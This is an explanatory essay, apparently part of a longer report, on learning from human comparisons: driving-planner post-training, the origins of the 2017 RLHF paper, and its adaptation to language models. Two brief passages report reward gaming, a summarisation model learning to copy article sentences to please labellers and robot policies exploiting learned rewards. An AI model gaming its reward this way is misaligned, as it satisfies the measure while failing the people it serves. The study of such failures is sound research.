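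Oh and colleagues suggest that selection helps little after pretraining, in which a model first learns from a huge amount of text. A pretrained model already writes reasonable responses, so almost any pair is useful. That may be part of the explanation, but Google DeepMind's Gemma model was pretrained too. Pretraining could even help selection, because it provides good features and leaves less for the reward model to learn.

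Reducing the number of labels matters more when each one is expensive. When another program supplies the labels, an engineer can generate more, and in the time Oh and colleagues needed for one round with chosen pairs, they could have completed 20 rounds with random pairs. At the 2017 rate of $36 for 5,000 human labels, halving the number saves only $18. An answer from someone walking in an exoskeleton, or from a doctor comparing medical advice, costs far more, so even a modest reduction in labels can justify a long computation.

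An engineer can run a small trial with two reward models, one trained on chosen pairs and the other on the same number of random pairs. The engineer should test both on the same randomly drawn pairs, because pairs picked by the selection rule would not represent the situations in which the reward model will be used.

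## Using comparisons in driving

A car behind a slow lorry can usually pass it safely in several ways. It can move over early or late, briskly or gently, and leave more or less room. Rules can exclude the trajectories that end in a crash, but they don't determine which of the others a passenger would want. In their July 2026 survey, *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Yang, Wang and colleagues point out that the question in many traffic situations is which of several feasible trajectories is more appropriate. Copying recorded human driving doesn't answer that question, because two trajectories can be equally far from the recording even if one brakes and accelerates hard and the other is smooth.

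### How people want to be driven

Basu and colleagues found that people tend to want a car that drives more defensively than they do. In the first of two sessions, fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route, using a steering wheel and pedals in front of a projection screen. At a later date, they sat as passengers while the car drove parts of the route in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery, shuffled the order and smoothed out jitter from the simulator's controls so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving. Participants rated every ride for comfort, safety, everyday use and similarity to their own driving.

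The researchers scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the gap to the car ahead and the speed in turns. Nine of the 15 people preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four driving tasks, and the preferred styles were more defensive on average (p = 0.012). The difference was significant on only two of the four tasks when each was tested separately. The test also counted each person's tasks as separate observations, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the p-value suggests.

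People mostly wanted the driving style they believed was theirs. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% gave their top rating to the ride they thought was most like their own driving, but 46% to 67% had misidentified it. One participant, watching a replay of their own lane change, complained that "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably."

*Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), another simulator study, also found that people misidentified their own style and rated it below two others. People who trust self-driving cars may be an exception. *Do Passengers Want Self-driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?*, an article from Florida Atlantic University, reports that they wanted a car that matched their own driving. If they were describing their own driving, though, they may have described how they imagine they drive, as Basu's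 participants did.

In Basu's study, the difference between how people drove and how they wanted to be driven changed with the task, so a program that learns from comparisons between rides would have to collect them in several situations.

### From a few weights to a whole planner

In 2017, Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons to learn a few weights for features that a designer had chosen. Much recent research instead trains an end-to-end planner, a single network that maps camera images, a navigation command and the car's speed to a trajectory for the next few seconds. Such a network can have more than 100 million parameters.

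Training begins with imitation of human drivers. Post-training then refines the planner, and Yang and colleagues sort the methods by what guides them: a stronger teacher, preferences between trajectories, numerical rewards, or a check that picks among the planner's outputs while the car drives. The preference methods usually skip the reward model and use direct preference optimisation (DPO). For a preferred trajectory A and a rejected trajectory B, the loss is

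loss = −ln σ(β[ln(π(A)/π₀(A)) − ln(π(B)/π₀(B))])

Here π is the planner's current probability of choosing a trajectory, π₀ is its probability before this stage, σ is the logistic function and β controls how strongly the comparison counts. Suppose the planner initially gave A and B a probability of 1% each and now gives A 2% and B 0.5%. With β = 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.63.

The formula applies whether the choice of A comes from a rule, a driver who takes the wheel, another model or a human rater, but only some of these choices reflect what anybody wants.

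### Pairs made by rules

Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DriveDPO*, wanted to correct a flaw in imitation: in an emergency stop, a standard loss penalises stopping a metre too late no more than stopping a metre too early. Their method works as follows:

1. The program groups recorded human driving into 8,192 typical trajectories, and the planner learns to give each one a probability.
2. A simulator plays out each trajectory and scores it by fixed rules.
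3. The planner trains on a mixture of that score and closeness to what the human driver did.
4. The program draws 1,024 trajectories from the planner. It labels the one with the best combined score "preferred". Among those with a rule score below 0.3, it labels the one closest to the human's path "rejected".
5. The planner trains on these pairs with the DPO loss.

Step 4 picks out trajectories that look human but are dangerous. The rule score comes from NAVSIM, a benchmark built on recordings of real traffic:

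score = no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each part runs from 0 to 1, and benchmark results are the total multiplied by 100. DPO raised the planner's result from 88.8 to 90.0, compared with 94.8 for human drivers. Using the trajectory with the lowest combined score as the rejected one gave 89.3, so more than half of the gain came from choosing harder pairs.

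A planner can also learn from labels on single trajectories instead of pairs, as *Efficient Multi-Modal Planning with Reward-Guided Preference Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows. A program takes the quarter of the candidate trajectories closest to the human's path and calculates a reward for each from its closeness to that path and the NAVSIM rules. Trajectories with rewards above one threshold are labeled desirable, and those below a second threshold are labeled undesirable. Training on both the labels and the rewards raised the NAVSIM score from 88.3 to 89.6. Chen and colleagues did not test the rewards without the labels, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the labels.

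Neither method learns a person's preference between trajectories. People contributed demonstrations in the form of recorded driving, and the benchmark's designers chose to weight progress two and a half times as heavily as comfort. A passenger's willingness to arrive a minute later for a smoother ride does not affect the result.

### Learning from takeovers

A driver who takes the wheel has rejected what the car was doing, so a takeover is a kind of comparison. *TakeAD* (2025) describes a planner post-trained in five rounds, each with 6,000 to 9,000 takeover samples. In every round, the planner first imitated the expert's corrections from all rounds so far, then trained on preferences from the newest ones. On Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark in which other traffic reacts to the car, the share of routes the planner completed successfully rose from 25% to 41%. This gain reflects both imitation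 and preference training. The expert was a program with full knowledge of the simulated scene.

In *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025), a real person supervises a simulated car. Once a second, the program draws the path the car will follow if it keeps its current steering and acceleration. If the path leads to a crash, the person takes over with a gamepad. The program records that the person prefers their own action to the car's, both now and at each of the next four predicted positions. It then trains the car's policy to imitate the person and satisfy these preferences.

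After 10,000 steps, of which the person drove 2,900, the policy succeeded in 76% of test drives, compared with 46% for the best of the other methods. In tests with a program as the expert, the full method reached 81%, imitation alone 42% and preferences alone 4%, so the preferences work as an addition to demonstrations. Most of the preferences are guesses, because the person never actually faced the predicted positions. Extending the guesses beyond four positions eventually made the policy worse.

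*Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) used 11,162 driver takeovers from production vehicles in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. Drivers often take over late, and sometimes when the car's plan was fine, so a planner that copies them can learn to react late or to avoid reasonable manoeuvres.

To get around this, the program assembles alternatives for the seconds before each takeover. They include the planner's own plans, random variations on them, and the driver's correction moved forward by 0.5 to 2.5 seconds. A separate network learns to score them. One part of its training favours trajectories close to the recorded driving. The other applies to the six-second paths that contain a takeover:

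loss = ln(1 + e^(s(recorded) − s(alternatives)))

Here s(alternatives) is a kind of average score for the set of alternatives. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss for the answer "something else would have been better", and it leaves open which alternative the driver would have chosen. If one alternative scores clearly higher than the recorded path, it becomes the new training target. That happened in about a third of cases, and the planner then trained on the revised targets.

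Ren and colleagues tested the planners in 587 scenes reconstructed from other takeovers. Success meant passing automatic checks, mainly for collisions, and the other vehicles followed their recorded paths whatever the car did. The original planner succeeded in 70.9% of the scenes, a planner that copied the drivers in 75.3%, and the new one in 81.6%, or 63 more scenes than the original. In a related test, a method based on *TakeAD* that scored the driver's correction as preferred to the car's plan reached 76%, against 81% for the new method. A plausible reason for the gap is that the corrections came late.

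When people take over from a self-driving car, they reveal preferences mostly about danger and wrong turns. Takeovers reveal little about driving style, because a passenger who finds a lane change slightly abrupt will rarely grab the wheel.

### Human raters and the models that replace them

Some driving data contains people's direct judgements. Yang and colleagues describe the Waymo Open Dataset for End-to-End Driving, which includes a score based on feedback from human raters, and DriveCritic, a vision-language model trained on people's pairwise choices. In both cases, the target is a rater's preference rather than a passenger's.

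The survey lists four planners with both a Waymo rater score and an average distance from the recorded path. The two measures give the same ranking, except that second and third place are swapped. Four planners are too few to show whether ratings add much, but so far planners that imitate the recorded path more closely also seem to get higher ratings.

In other systems, a vision-language model makes the choice itself. VL-DPO, also in the survey, uses one to generate preference pairs from a planner's drives, which reduces the need for human labels. The planner then learns the model's preferences, which have to be checked separately against human preferences.

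Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, made such a check in a racing game. Their system starts from one sentence, which asks the car to "win races while obeying standard motorsport racing rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". It then repeats these steps four times:

1. A language model writes ten reward functions.
2. The program keeps the five that agree best with earlier preferences, as measured by the trajectory alignment coefficient.
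3. Reinforcement learning trains an agent on each of the five.
4. A vision-language model compares the agents two at a time, using video and driving data, and the Bradley–Terry model ranks them.
5. A person comments on the winner, and the comments go into the next request for reward functions.

Ten people who knew the game also compared agents from these rounds. The model's choices matched theirs 74% of the time, and the people agreed with each other 79% of the time. When the model had only video, as the people did, its match rate fell to 63%, so it apparently relied heavily on the numbers it otherwise received.

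Ma and colleagues compared the final agents with GT Sophy, a superhuman racing agent with a reward function that experts had refined over time. They used the worst of five GT Sophy agents to set limits on contact with other cars and time off the track.

| Version | Runs within the limits | Runs that placed better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, a person's comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
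| One reward per round, a person's comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, a language model's comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The comparisons helped find good agents, but without a person's comments most runs broke the limits. The filter in step 2 probably added little, because it needed about 100 preferences to predict well and each round supplied ten. The comparisons were used to select among rewards that a language model wrote, not to train a reward model, so the only personal preferences were those of the person who commented, who was one of the researchers.

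### The older method with simulated passengers

Researchers still use the Bayesian method for rewards with a few weights. In *Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving*, Mo, Wang and colleagues (October 2026) used it to learn how a passenger weighs speed, gentle acceleration and motion sickness. Their program samples the posterior over three weights, predicts choices with the Bradley–Terry model and picks pairs of rides by volume removal. The weight on collision risk stays fixed, so a passenger who prefers speed can't lower it.

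The car is meant to measure the passenger's emotions during each one-minute ride, and the program treats the ride with the higher average as the better one, so the passenger never has to compare rides. In the tests, the emotions came from formulas for three imaginary passengers. Alice cares only about speed, Bob trades speed against comfort and sickness, and Zoey likes speed until her sickness reaches a threshold, at which point her score drops sharply. Each passenger had three versions, with low, medium or high susceptibility to sickness.

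After 256 rides per version, average emotion had improved in seven of the nine cases. Each average covers only four test rides, and in two of Alice's cases three of the four did not improve. The clearest failure was the version of Zoey most susceptible to sickness, who spent 7.75 seconds above her threshold in one ride and whose average fell from 0.7 to −33. A weighted sum can penalize sickness heavily, but it can't set a level that sickness must never exceed.

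The weights are also hard to interpret. The Bob most susceptible to motion sickness dislikes it, yet the program gave sickness a weight of only 0.03 and acceleration a weight of 0.42. Hard acceleration causes sickness, so a weight on either one can explain many of the same choices.

Real passengers would probably be harder to learn from than the formulas. Mo and colleagues exclude pairs of rides with identical features, but volume removal can still choose nearly identical ones. For those pairs, a person's measured emotions would often favor the worse ride, whereas the formulas always pick the better one, however small the difference.

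### What the comparisons miss

Ordinary driving contains few near-misses, so random pairs of clips provide little information about them. Shang and colleagues search for dangerous trajectories, and takeovers naturally provide hard cases. Mo and colleagues sensibly keep safety outside the learned preference, but the safety layer needs testing too. When their planner failed or its safety check intervened, the car sometimes exceeded its limits, once reaching a sideways acceleration of 11.7 metres per second squared against a limit of 2.2.

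Raters can tell from a clip whether a car cut someone off, but they need to ride in the car to judge its comfort, much as people need to wear an exoskeleton to judge how comfortable it is. A rater watching a clip doesn't feel the car brake. Basu's simulator didn't move either, and one participant complained about the lack of motion. Motion sickness also builds up over minutes, while a NAVSIM trajectory lasts four seconds.

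Benchmark scores are a worse substitute. In the NAVSIM results that Shang and colleagues list, every planner scores between 99.8 and 100 for comfort, even one that has no view of the road, so this score can't distinguish a pleasant ride from an unpleasant one. On Bench2Drive, which measures comfort differently, their own planner scored 27, while an older planner, VAD, scored 46 but completed half as many routes.

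High scores on one benchmark also don't carry over to another. The survey lists a planner called EvaDrive that scored 94.9 on NAVSIM, just above human drivers, but had a success rate of only 40% on Bench2Drive. AutoVLA scored lower on NAVSIM, at 89.1, but succeeded 58% of the time on Bench2Drive. In NAVSIM, the planner plans only once and traffic doesn't react, so the benchmark can't test whether the car recovers from its own mistakes. Gains of about one point, like those from the rule-based pairs, are weak evidence that a car drives better and almost no evidence that its passengers are happier.

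### Cars on the road

Ren and colleagues' work is the best evidence here that preference learning has reached production cars, at least as a source of data. Their planner was already running in those cars, which save 30 seconds of driving before and after every takeover, and one of the lead researchers lists an affiliation with Changan, a Chinese carmaker. The group says carmakers could send out the improved planner as a software update, but reports results only from reconstructed scenes. Yang and colleagues found a few other post-training projects that were tested on real vehicles, though differences in cars, sensors and routes make the results hard to compare.

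This research does not establish how common the practice is, which companies train on takeovers, how they filter out needless ones, or whether any of them asks passengers to choose between rides. The last question will matter more as cars become driverless, because a passenger in the back seat can't object by taking the wheel.

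## What the 2017 deep-learning paper took from earlier work

On 12 June 2017, Christiano and colleagues posted their paper on training deep neural networks from human preferences. Their system used much the same loop as the first papers on preference-based reinforcement learning, which had appeared six years earlier. The similarity alone doesn't show where the team got the idea, because people working on the same problem often find the same solution.

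Two pieces of research can be related in at least four ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Relation | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| The later team borrowed the idea | Team members say so, or they knew the earlier method before designing their own and copied an unusual detail |
| They knew the earlier work and cited it, but did not build on it | The paper mentions the work, and the design doesn't depend on it |
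| They reached the idea separately | A dated document describes the idea, and nothing suggests that its author had read the earlier work |
| The other work appeared too late to matter | Its authors published it after the team had finished, and nobody had shared a draft |

A citation shows only that someone on the team knew of a work by the time they finished writing. They may have started from it, found it later while looking for related research, or added it because a reader suggested it. One reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues thought its method was too close to that of a 2016 paper by Wirth and others. This may be why the conference version cites the 2016 paper in one more place than the longer online version does.

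The 2017 paper also had six authors, from OpenAI, DeepMind and Google Brain. One of them could have borrowed an idea from earlier work while another came up with the same idea independently.

### The debts they state

Christiano and colleagues list ten earlier works on reinforcement learning from ratings or rankings, but they connect specific parts of their method to only a few.

Of the earlier work, the 2012 and 2014 papers by Akrour and his co-authors have the broadest overlap with the 2017 paper. The 2017 team write that their algorithm "follows the same basic approach" as those papers, in which a program fits a score to an expert's comparisons and uses it to find the next policy to show. The phrase doesn't show whether the team started from those papers or noticed the similarity afterwards.

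Christiano and colleagues say that their way of collecting feedback "closely follows" a 2012 paper by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in which a person compares two short clips. Akrour's expert had judged whole runs, so clips were not the obvious choice. Comparing clips is the part of the method that Christiano and colleagues most probably borrowed.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" describes its rule for choosing questions as similar to that of Daniel and colleagues (2014), but the similarity is loose. Daniel and colleagues' robot-grasping program requested ratings of grasps that were promising but uncertain, while the 2017 program requested comparisons on which its reward networks' predictions differed. Both rules follow the general principle of asking where the model is unsure, which was already standard in machine learning.

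"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" credits its formula for turning rewards into choices to Bradley and Terry's 1952 paper and a choice rule from psychology, and compares it to chess ratings. None of the methods the paper follows most closely used this formula. Akrour's group used a margin between scores and later an error threshold, Wilson's group used the normal distribution, and Daniel's group collected ratings. The 2017 team could have taken the formula directly from statistics.

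Christiano and colleagues also cite work that had little influence on their method. They credit Akrour's 2012 paper with the idea of choosing questions by the expected value of the information, but leave it to future work. They also say that their system could be seen as an instance of cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a 2016 framework in which a person and a robot play a game to maximise the person's reward, though the system's design doesn't depend on this interpretation.

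### What they changed

Christiano and colleagues present scale as their main contribution. They say Akrour's methods handled small discrete problems and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where a weighted sum of hand-coded features could serve as the reward. The 2017 tasks included simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom and video games that the program received only as images. The reward therefore had to be a neural network, which led to other changes, such as averaging several networks and training the reward and the policy at the same time.

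Comparing clips instead of whole runs saved people's time. Christiano and colleagues estimate that they collected about 100 times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times as much human time, which would mean that each comparison took less than a tenth as long. The estimate is partly hypothetical, because a program answered the questions in Akrour's 2012 tests. In the conference version, Christiano's team say more cautiously that whole runs "would require" about ten times as much human time per comparison.

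They also changed Wilson's questions, which compared two clips that began in the same state, so that any difference came from the behaviour. The 2017 clips almost always began in different states, because the program could not reset a complex simulation to an arbitrary state. A car might therefore look better in one clip only because it started with a wider gap in the next lane. The team found that the method still worked, even when the people comparing the clips did not understand it.

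Real people answered the 2017 system's questions, whereas Wilson's group had used only a simulated labeller. Christiano had also considered simulating the answers, but Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, recalls that his manager at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, persuaded him that human feedback would be more compelling. Daniel's group and others had already trained machines with real human feedback, so using it was new only compared with the methods that the 2017 system most resembled.

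The three reviewers disagreed about how much the paper contributed. One recommended accepting it because the problem was important and the results were promising. Another wrote that it "implements previously existing systems" on much larger problems and called the extension trivial. The third, who mentioned the 2016 paper by Wirth and others, found the contribution rather incremental. The reviews confirm that specialists in 2017 saw a close resemblance to earlier work, but reviewers can't tell from a manuscript which papers its authors had read beforehand.

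### A separate route through AI alignment

Christiano had been writing about a similar method for use in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. In his blog essay *Efficient feedback*, he discussed how to make human feedback efficient enough for that work, using the example of a program that answers questions in ordinary language.

The usual way to train such a program was to collect human answers and have it imitate them. Christiano objected that imitation gives no credit to a good answer that differs from the human one. It also doesn't teach the program to admit that it doesn't know something that every person knows. A person could score the program's own answers instead, but the answers would change as the program learned, and each new program would need new scores.

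Christiano proposed training a second program, an evaluator, to predict the person's judgements. The evaluator would train the question-answering program, and the two would learn in parallel. Active learning would choose the most informative cases for the person to judge. Christiano was unsure whether the evaluator should predict scores or comparisons, but he thought comparisons had an advantage because people can become stricter about which answers they prefer as the program improves, whereas scores would need constant adjustment.

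The essay thus contains most of the 2017 loop, but no robots or video clips. Its final part relates the proposal to active learning and semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled data, but does not mention preference-based reinforcement learning. This omission means more than a missing reference in a blog post usually would, because Christiano was describing the nearest existing research, and Akrour's papers would have belonged there.

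The essay probably dates from 2015. Christiano published it on *Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, and he and five co-authors dated the blog to 2015 when they cited it in June 2016. In 2023, he recalled that his first post on the topic was in 2015. Neither date is specific to this essay, but the essay describes the method as still needing research, so he almost certainly wrote it before the 2017 experiments.

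In another essay, *Optimizing with comparisons*, Christiano wrote that he preferred comparisons because, when he imagined rating a program's output, he often had no absolute sense of how good it was. Choosing between two outputs felt much easier. He thought the most important application was to predict which of two outputs a person would prefer and train a program on the predictions. Comparisons would help most early in training, when all the outputs would be bad.

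The mathematics in that essay differs from Akrour's and the 2017 team's. Christiano treats a comparison as a game between two outputs, in which the preferred one wins. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No reward function can represent these preferences, because it would have to score A above itself. In the game, the best strategy is to produce each output a third of the time, as in rock, paper, scissors. When preferences are consistent, the game reduces to maximising an ordinary score.

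By 2017, Christiano and his co-authors had settled on an ordinary reward for each step, added up over a clip. The essays could be the source of the trained evaluator, the parallel training and the use of comparisons, but not of the clips, which Wilson's group had used, or of adding up rewards over time, which is standard in reinforcement learning.

Christiano's later accounts are consistent with this route. In *Scalable AI control*, a set of slides posted in January 2017, Christiano (2017) called producing a reward function the key challenge in aligning one kind of reinforcement learning. In his plan, an expert would train a weak agent by demonstration or feedback. The expert and the agent would then work together to find better decisions, and the process would repeat.

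Christiano gave the same motive in 2023, recalling that he wanted to put basic human feedback into practice so that researchers could work on its deeper problems, such as how to judge consequences that people find hard to evaluate. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to considered training on expensive human judgements impractical. This suggests that most of them worked outside preference-based reinforcement learning, where researchers had been trying it on small problems for years.

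He also recalls that Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, helped him try the method on language models in mid-2017, but the results did not look good enough to scale up. The attempt fits the essay about question answering and suggests that robots and video games were test cases for the method rather than its intended use.

Christiano's recollection needs some caution because he wrote it years later, while defending this research against critics who thought it had done more harm than good. That gave him a reason to emphasise its connection to safety. But the same motive appears in the essays and slides, which predate the dispute.

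### What the team knew before 2017

Christiano may have had the idea without reading Akrour, but the team did not design their system in ignorance of earlier work. Much of the evidence comes from Jan Leike, the second author of the 2017 paper. He was also one of the four authors of a paper for a workshop in 2016. There, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020), in *Active Reinforcement Learning*, as the later online version is called, studied an agent that normally cannot see its reward. At each step it chooses an action and decides whether to pay a fixed cost to see the reward for it. Its aim is to maximise

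total reward − total cost of looking

If a look lowers the agent's score by 1 point, the agent should look only when it expects the information to gain it more than 1 point through better later decisions. This problem resembles choosing which questions to ask a person, and the 2017 paper cited this paper alongside Akrour's on the value of information.

In their workshop paper, Krueger and colleagues cite a survey of preference-based reinforcement learning, the grasping study by Daniel's group, and TAMER, a method for training agents with live human feedback. Leike therefore knew of all three at least several months before the 2017 paper. However, the agent in the workshop paper observes numerical rewards, so that paper doesn't link Leike to comparisons of clips.

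Christiano and Amodei also knew the grasping study. In June 2016, they and four co-authors proposed research on agents that see their reward only some of the time. They cited the grasping study as a version of this with direct human feedback, and said their discussion drew heavily on an essay from Christiano's blog. They suggested trying the idea on Atari games and then on harder tasks such as robot locomotion, perhaps with a person supplying the rewards. The 2017 team tested its system on Atari games and simulated walking robots, with comparisons in place of rewards.

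Evidence from outside the team is weaker. Owain Evans, a researcher at Oxford, lists three ways to tell a learning agent what to do in *Human Preferences and Human Control for Reinforcement Learners*, a set of slides posted in January 2017. In one of them, a person provides rewards while the agent learns, and his examples are TAMER and active reward learning. Evans names Leike as a collaborator, and the 2017 team thanked Evans for reading a draft. The slides show what someone close to the team knew five months before the paper appeared, but Evans may have received the draft after the experiments were over.

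Olivier Pietquin and Bilal Piot also read drafts. They had co-written a 2016 paper on learning a reward from scores, which the team cited. It is also unclear whether they influenced the design through earlier conversations or only told the team what to cite.

Christiano seems to have reached the general scheme independently by about 2015. By the time the team built a system, some of its members knew the literature on human feedback, and they probably took the format of their questions from it. Early drafts, code or emails could change this account, for example by showing that Christiano had read Akrour's papers before he wrote the essay.

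### The driving study of July 2017

Sadigh and colleagues presented the best-known early study on teaching a car by comparison at a robotics conference in July 2017, a month after the deep-learning paper went online. Neither group could have drawn on the other's published paper while planning its experiments, so RLHF did not grow out of the published car study.

Christiano and colleagues also don't mention the driving study in their discussion of related work or in the reference list of their longer version. The related-work section of the conference version omits it too, although that conference took place in December.

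Christiano's team may have heard about Sadigh's driving project through private contact. Christiano's January slides give his affiliation as UC Berkeley, where Sadigh and her co-authors also worked. One of those co-authors, Anca Dragan, helped write the 2016 paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Christiano's team cited in 2017. But there is no sign that anyone told them about the project, and the methods differ in ways that make copying unlikely. Unlike Christiano's team, Sadigh and colleagues learned a few feature weights, kept a posterior over them and synthesised each question from the car's controls.

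The driving study and the deep-learning paper both use the logistic formula for choices, but each group could have taken it from statistics. They also share a background in machine-learning research on preferences. Sadigh and colleagues say they built on label ranking, in which a program learns to put a set of options in order. The deep-learning team cited a 2012 paper by Fürnkranz and colleagues that used label ranking to rank actions. The two papers therefore look like parallel developments that share some sources.

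By 2017, researchers had arrived at similar methods several times. In a comment on his 2023 essay, Christiano wrote that RLHF was certain to be developed eventually. The repeated discoveries support his claim about the idea, but they are weaker evidence of how soon another team would have made it work with large neural networks.

### TAMER as a rival ancestor

If we define an ancestor as the first method that learns to predict human feedback and then acts on its predictions, TAMER fits better than Akrour's work. W. Bradley Knox, who later worked on the studies of driving rewards and regret, published it with Peter Stone in 2009. A person watches the agent and gives positive or negative feedback as it acts. The program learns to predict this feedback, and the agent favours actions with more positive predicted feedback.

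With live feedback, unlike with recorded clips, the program has to work out which action the person is judging, since they may press a button half a second after a car swerves. Krueger and colleagues note that TAMER explicitly allows for such delays and for noise in the responses, and that it usually treats the feedback as a judgement of how good an action is in the long run, not as an immediate reward. The agent can then choose well without planning far ahead, because the person has already taken the future into account.

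| Work | What the person judges | Answer | What the program learns | Tested with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER, 2009 | Behaviour as it happens | Rating | A model of the feedback | Yes |
| Akrour and colleagues, 2012 | Whole runs | Comparison | A weighted sum | No |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2012 | Short clips | Comparison | A target policy | No |
| Daniel and colleagues, 2014 | Whole grasps | Rating | A Gaussian process | Yes |
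| *Efficient feedback*, about 2015 | Answers to questions | Rating or comparison | An evaluator | Not tested |
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Short clips | Comparison | Neural networks | Yes |

No earlier work in the table matches the 2017 paper in every column. TAMER also learns a model of human feedback and gets that feedback from real people. Christiano and colleagues say their method differs because TAMER uses ratings, requires the person to watch the agent live, and had been applied only to tasks that an agent could learn orders of magnitude faster than theirs.

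The last difference matters most for scale. A person can watch an agent learn for an hour, but an Atari policy needs thousands of hours of play. The 2017 team collected feedback on less than 1% of the agent's experience and let the reward model score the rest. TAMER also had a learned model that could stand in for the person, so the idea already existed. The team credits TAMER with a learned reward function but never says they followed it, whereas they do say they followed Akrour's and Wilson's papers. TAMER is best classed as work they knew and cited, and perhaps as an influence on Leike.

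### Robotics or machine learning?

Most of the earlier research that Christiano and colleagues cite in the 2017 paper came from outside robotics, although eight of the paper's tasks used simulated robots and its conference page lists "Robotics" among the keywords. Of the ten works in their list on ratings and rankings, six appeared at conferences or workshops on machine learning and AI.

Only two of the earlier papers came from robotics venues: the 2015 paper by Daniel and colleagues on grasping, and a 2011 study in which people trained the controller of an artificial limb. The remaining two concerned language. One of them, from 2012, used preferences to learn how a computer should conduct a dialogue, so preference learning had been applied to conversation at least five years before the 2017 paper.

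The works with the closest stated links to the 2017 paper are also split between machine-learning and robotics conferences. Akrour's 2012 and 2014 papers and Wilson's 2012 paper appeared at machine-learning conferences. The 2014 grasping study appeared at Robotics: Science and Systems, where Sadigh and colleagues presented their driving study three years later.

Where a paper was published is an imperfect guide to its field, because robotics and machine learning overlapped. Akrour's group began with the problem of programming robot swarms and later worked with a small humanoid. Wilson's group tested their method on simulated machines. Many of the problems that made comparisons attractive came from robotics, as did the grasping study's example of a robot that asks for feedback when it is unsure. The methods that the 2017 team say they followed most closely came from machine-learning researchers,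 and nobody had yet shown that those methods worked with people.

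## What language-model training kept, dropped and added

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The loop used to train simulated robots in 2017 can also train a language model. People compare pieces of text, a network learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the model to raise the predicted score. Three OpenAI projects adapted this loop between 2019 and 2022. Christiano worked on all three, so they build directly on the 2017 paper. How much they drew on older research on robots and preferences is harder to trace.

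### From story endings to instructions

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, started from the 774-million-parameter language model GPT-2. In one task, labellers read a passage from a book and picked the most cheerful of four continuations. After 5,000 answers, people preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Training the model to summarise went less well. With 60,000 answers it learned to copy, and in news summaries it lifted whole sentences from the article 98% of the time. The researchers had asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually accurate.

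Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put more work into the labels in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored how often the labellers agreed with them. People preferred the Reddit summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with this feedback to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that had only been trained to imitate human-written summaries, the figure was 43%.

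*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) moved from single tasks to many kinds of instructions. Contractors wrote example responses for the model to imitate, then ranked the model's own responses. People preferred the resulting InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. The examples account for part of that gain, but models that also learned from comparisons did better than those trained on examples alone.

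| | Ziegler and colleagues | Stiennon and colleagues | Ouyang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model trained on the learned reward | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Human answers | 5,000 to 60,000 per task | 64,832 comparisons | Rankings for about 33,000 prompts |
| Each question | Pick the best of four | Compare two | Rank four to nine |
| When people answered | Before and during training | In large batches | Mostly before reinforcement learning |

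### What the three papers cite

Ziegler and colleagues mention a long history of learning rewards from people but give no references for it. They cite the 2017 paper and the 2018 Atari study, but none of the earlier preference work by Akrour, Wilson or Sadigh.

Stiennon and colleagues credit their reward model to learning to rank, in which a program learns to order search results from people's judgements or clicks. They cite the 2017 paper only as related research, although Christiano and Amodei co-wrote both papers. Crediting ranking research is still reasonable, because even the margin problem that Akrour's group solved in 2011 has the same form as one Thorsten Joachims applied to search clicks in 2002. Robot learning and summarisation could therefore each have drawn on ranking research separately.

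The summarisation paper also cites two works from robotics or close to it, though neither was the source of its method. One is a 2019 study in which learned robot rewards became unreliable as policies exploited them. The other is a 2020 paper on learning from many kinds of feedback, co-written by Anca Dragan, who had worked on the 2017 driving study.

Ouyang and colleagues write that RLHF was originally developed for "simple robots in simulated environments" and Atari games, and they too cite only the 2017 and 2018 papers for this. That is a fair account of the deep-learning work, but it leaves out the six years of preference-based reinforcement learning before it. The language projects still inherited whatever the 2017 team had borrowed from that earlier research, including the format of the questions, whether or not their researchers had read it.

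### One response instead of a long run

A robot's action changes the world, and the robot must then act again in the changed world. In InstructGPT's training, by contrast, the model receives a prompt and writes a response, the reward model scores the response, and the episode ends. Ouyang and colleagues call this a bandit environment, which means one decision followed by one reward. The model still chooses many tokens, but nothing outside the text changes while it writes.

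This removes several problems that robots have. A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, so both responses in every comparison start from the same place. Wilson's comparisons also shared a starting point, but the 2017 team's usually did not. The reward's unknown zero point could keep a car behind a lorry forever, but it is harmless for a language model because adding two points to every response's reward doesn't change which response is best.

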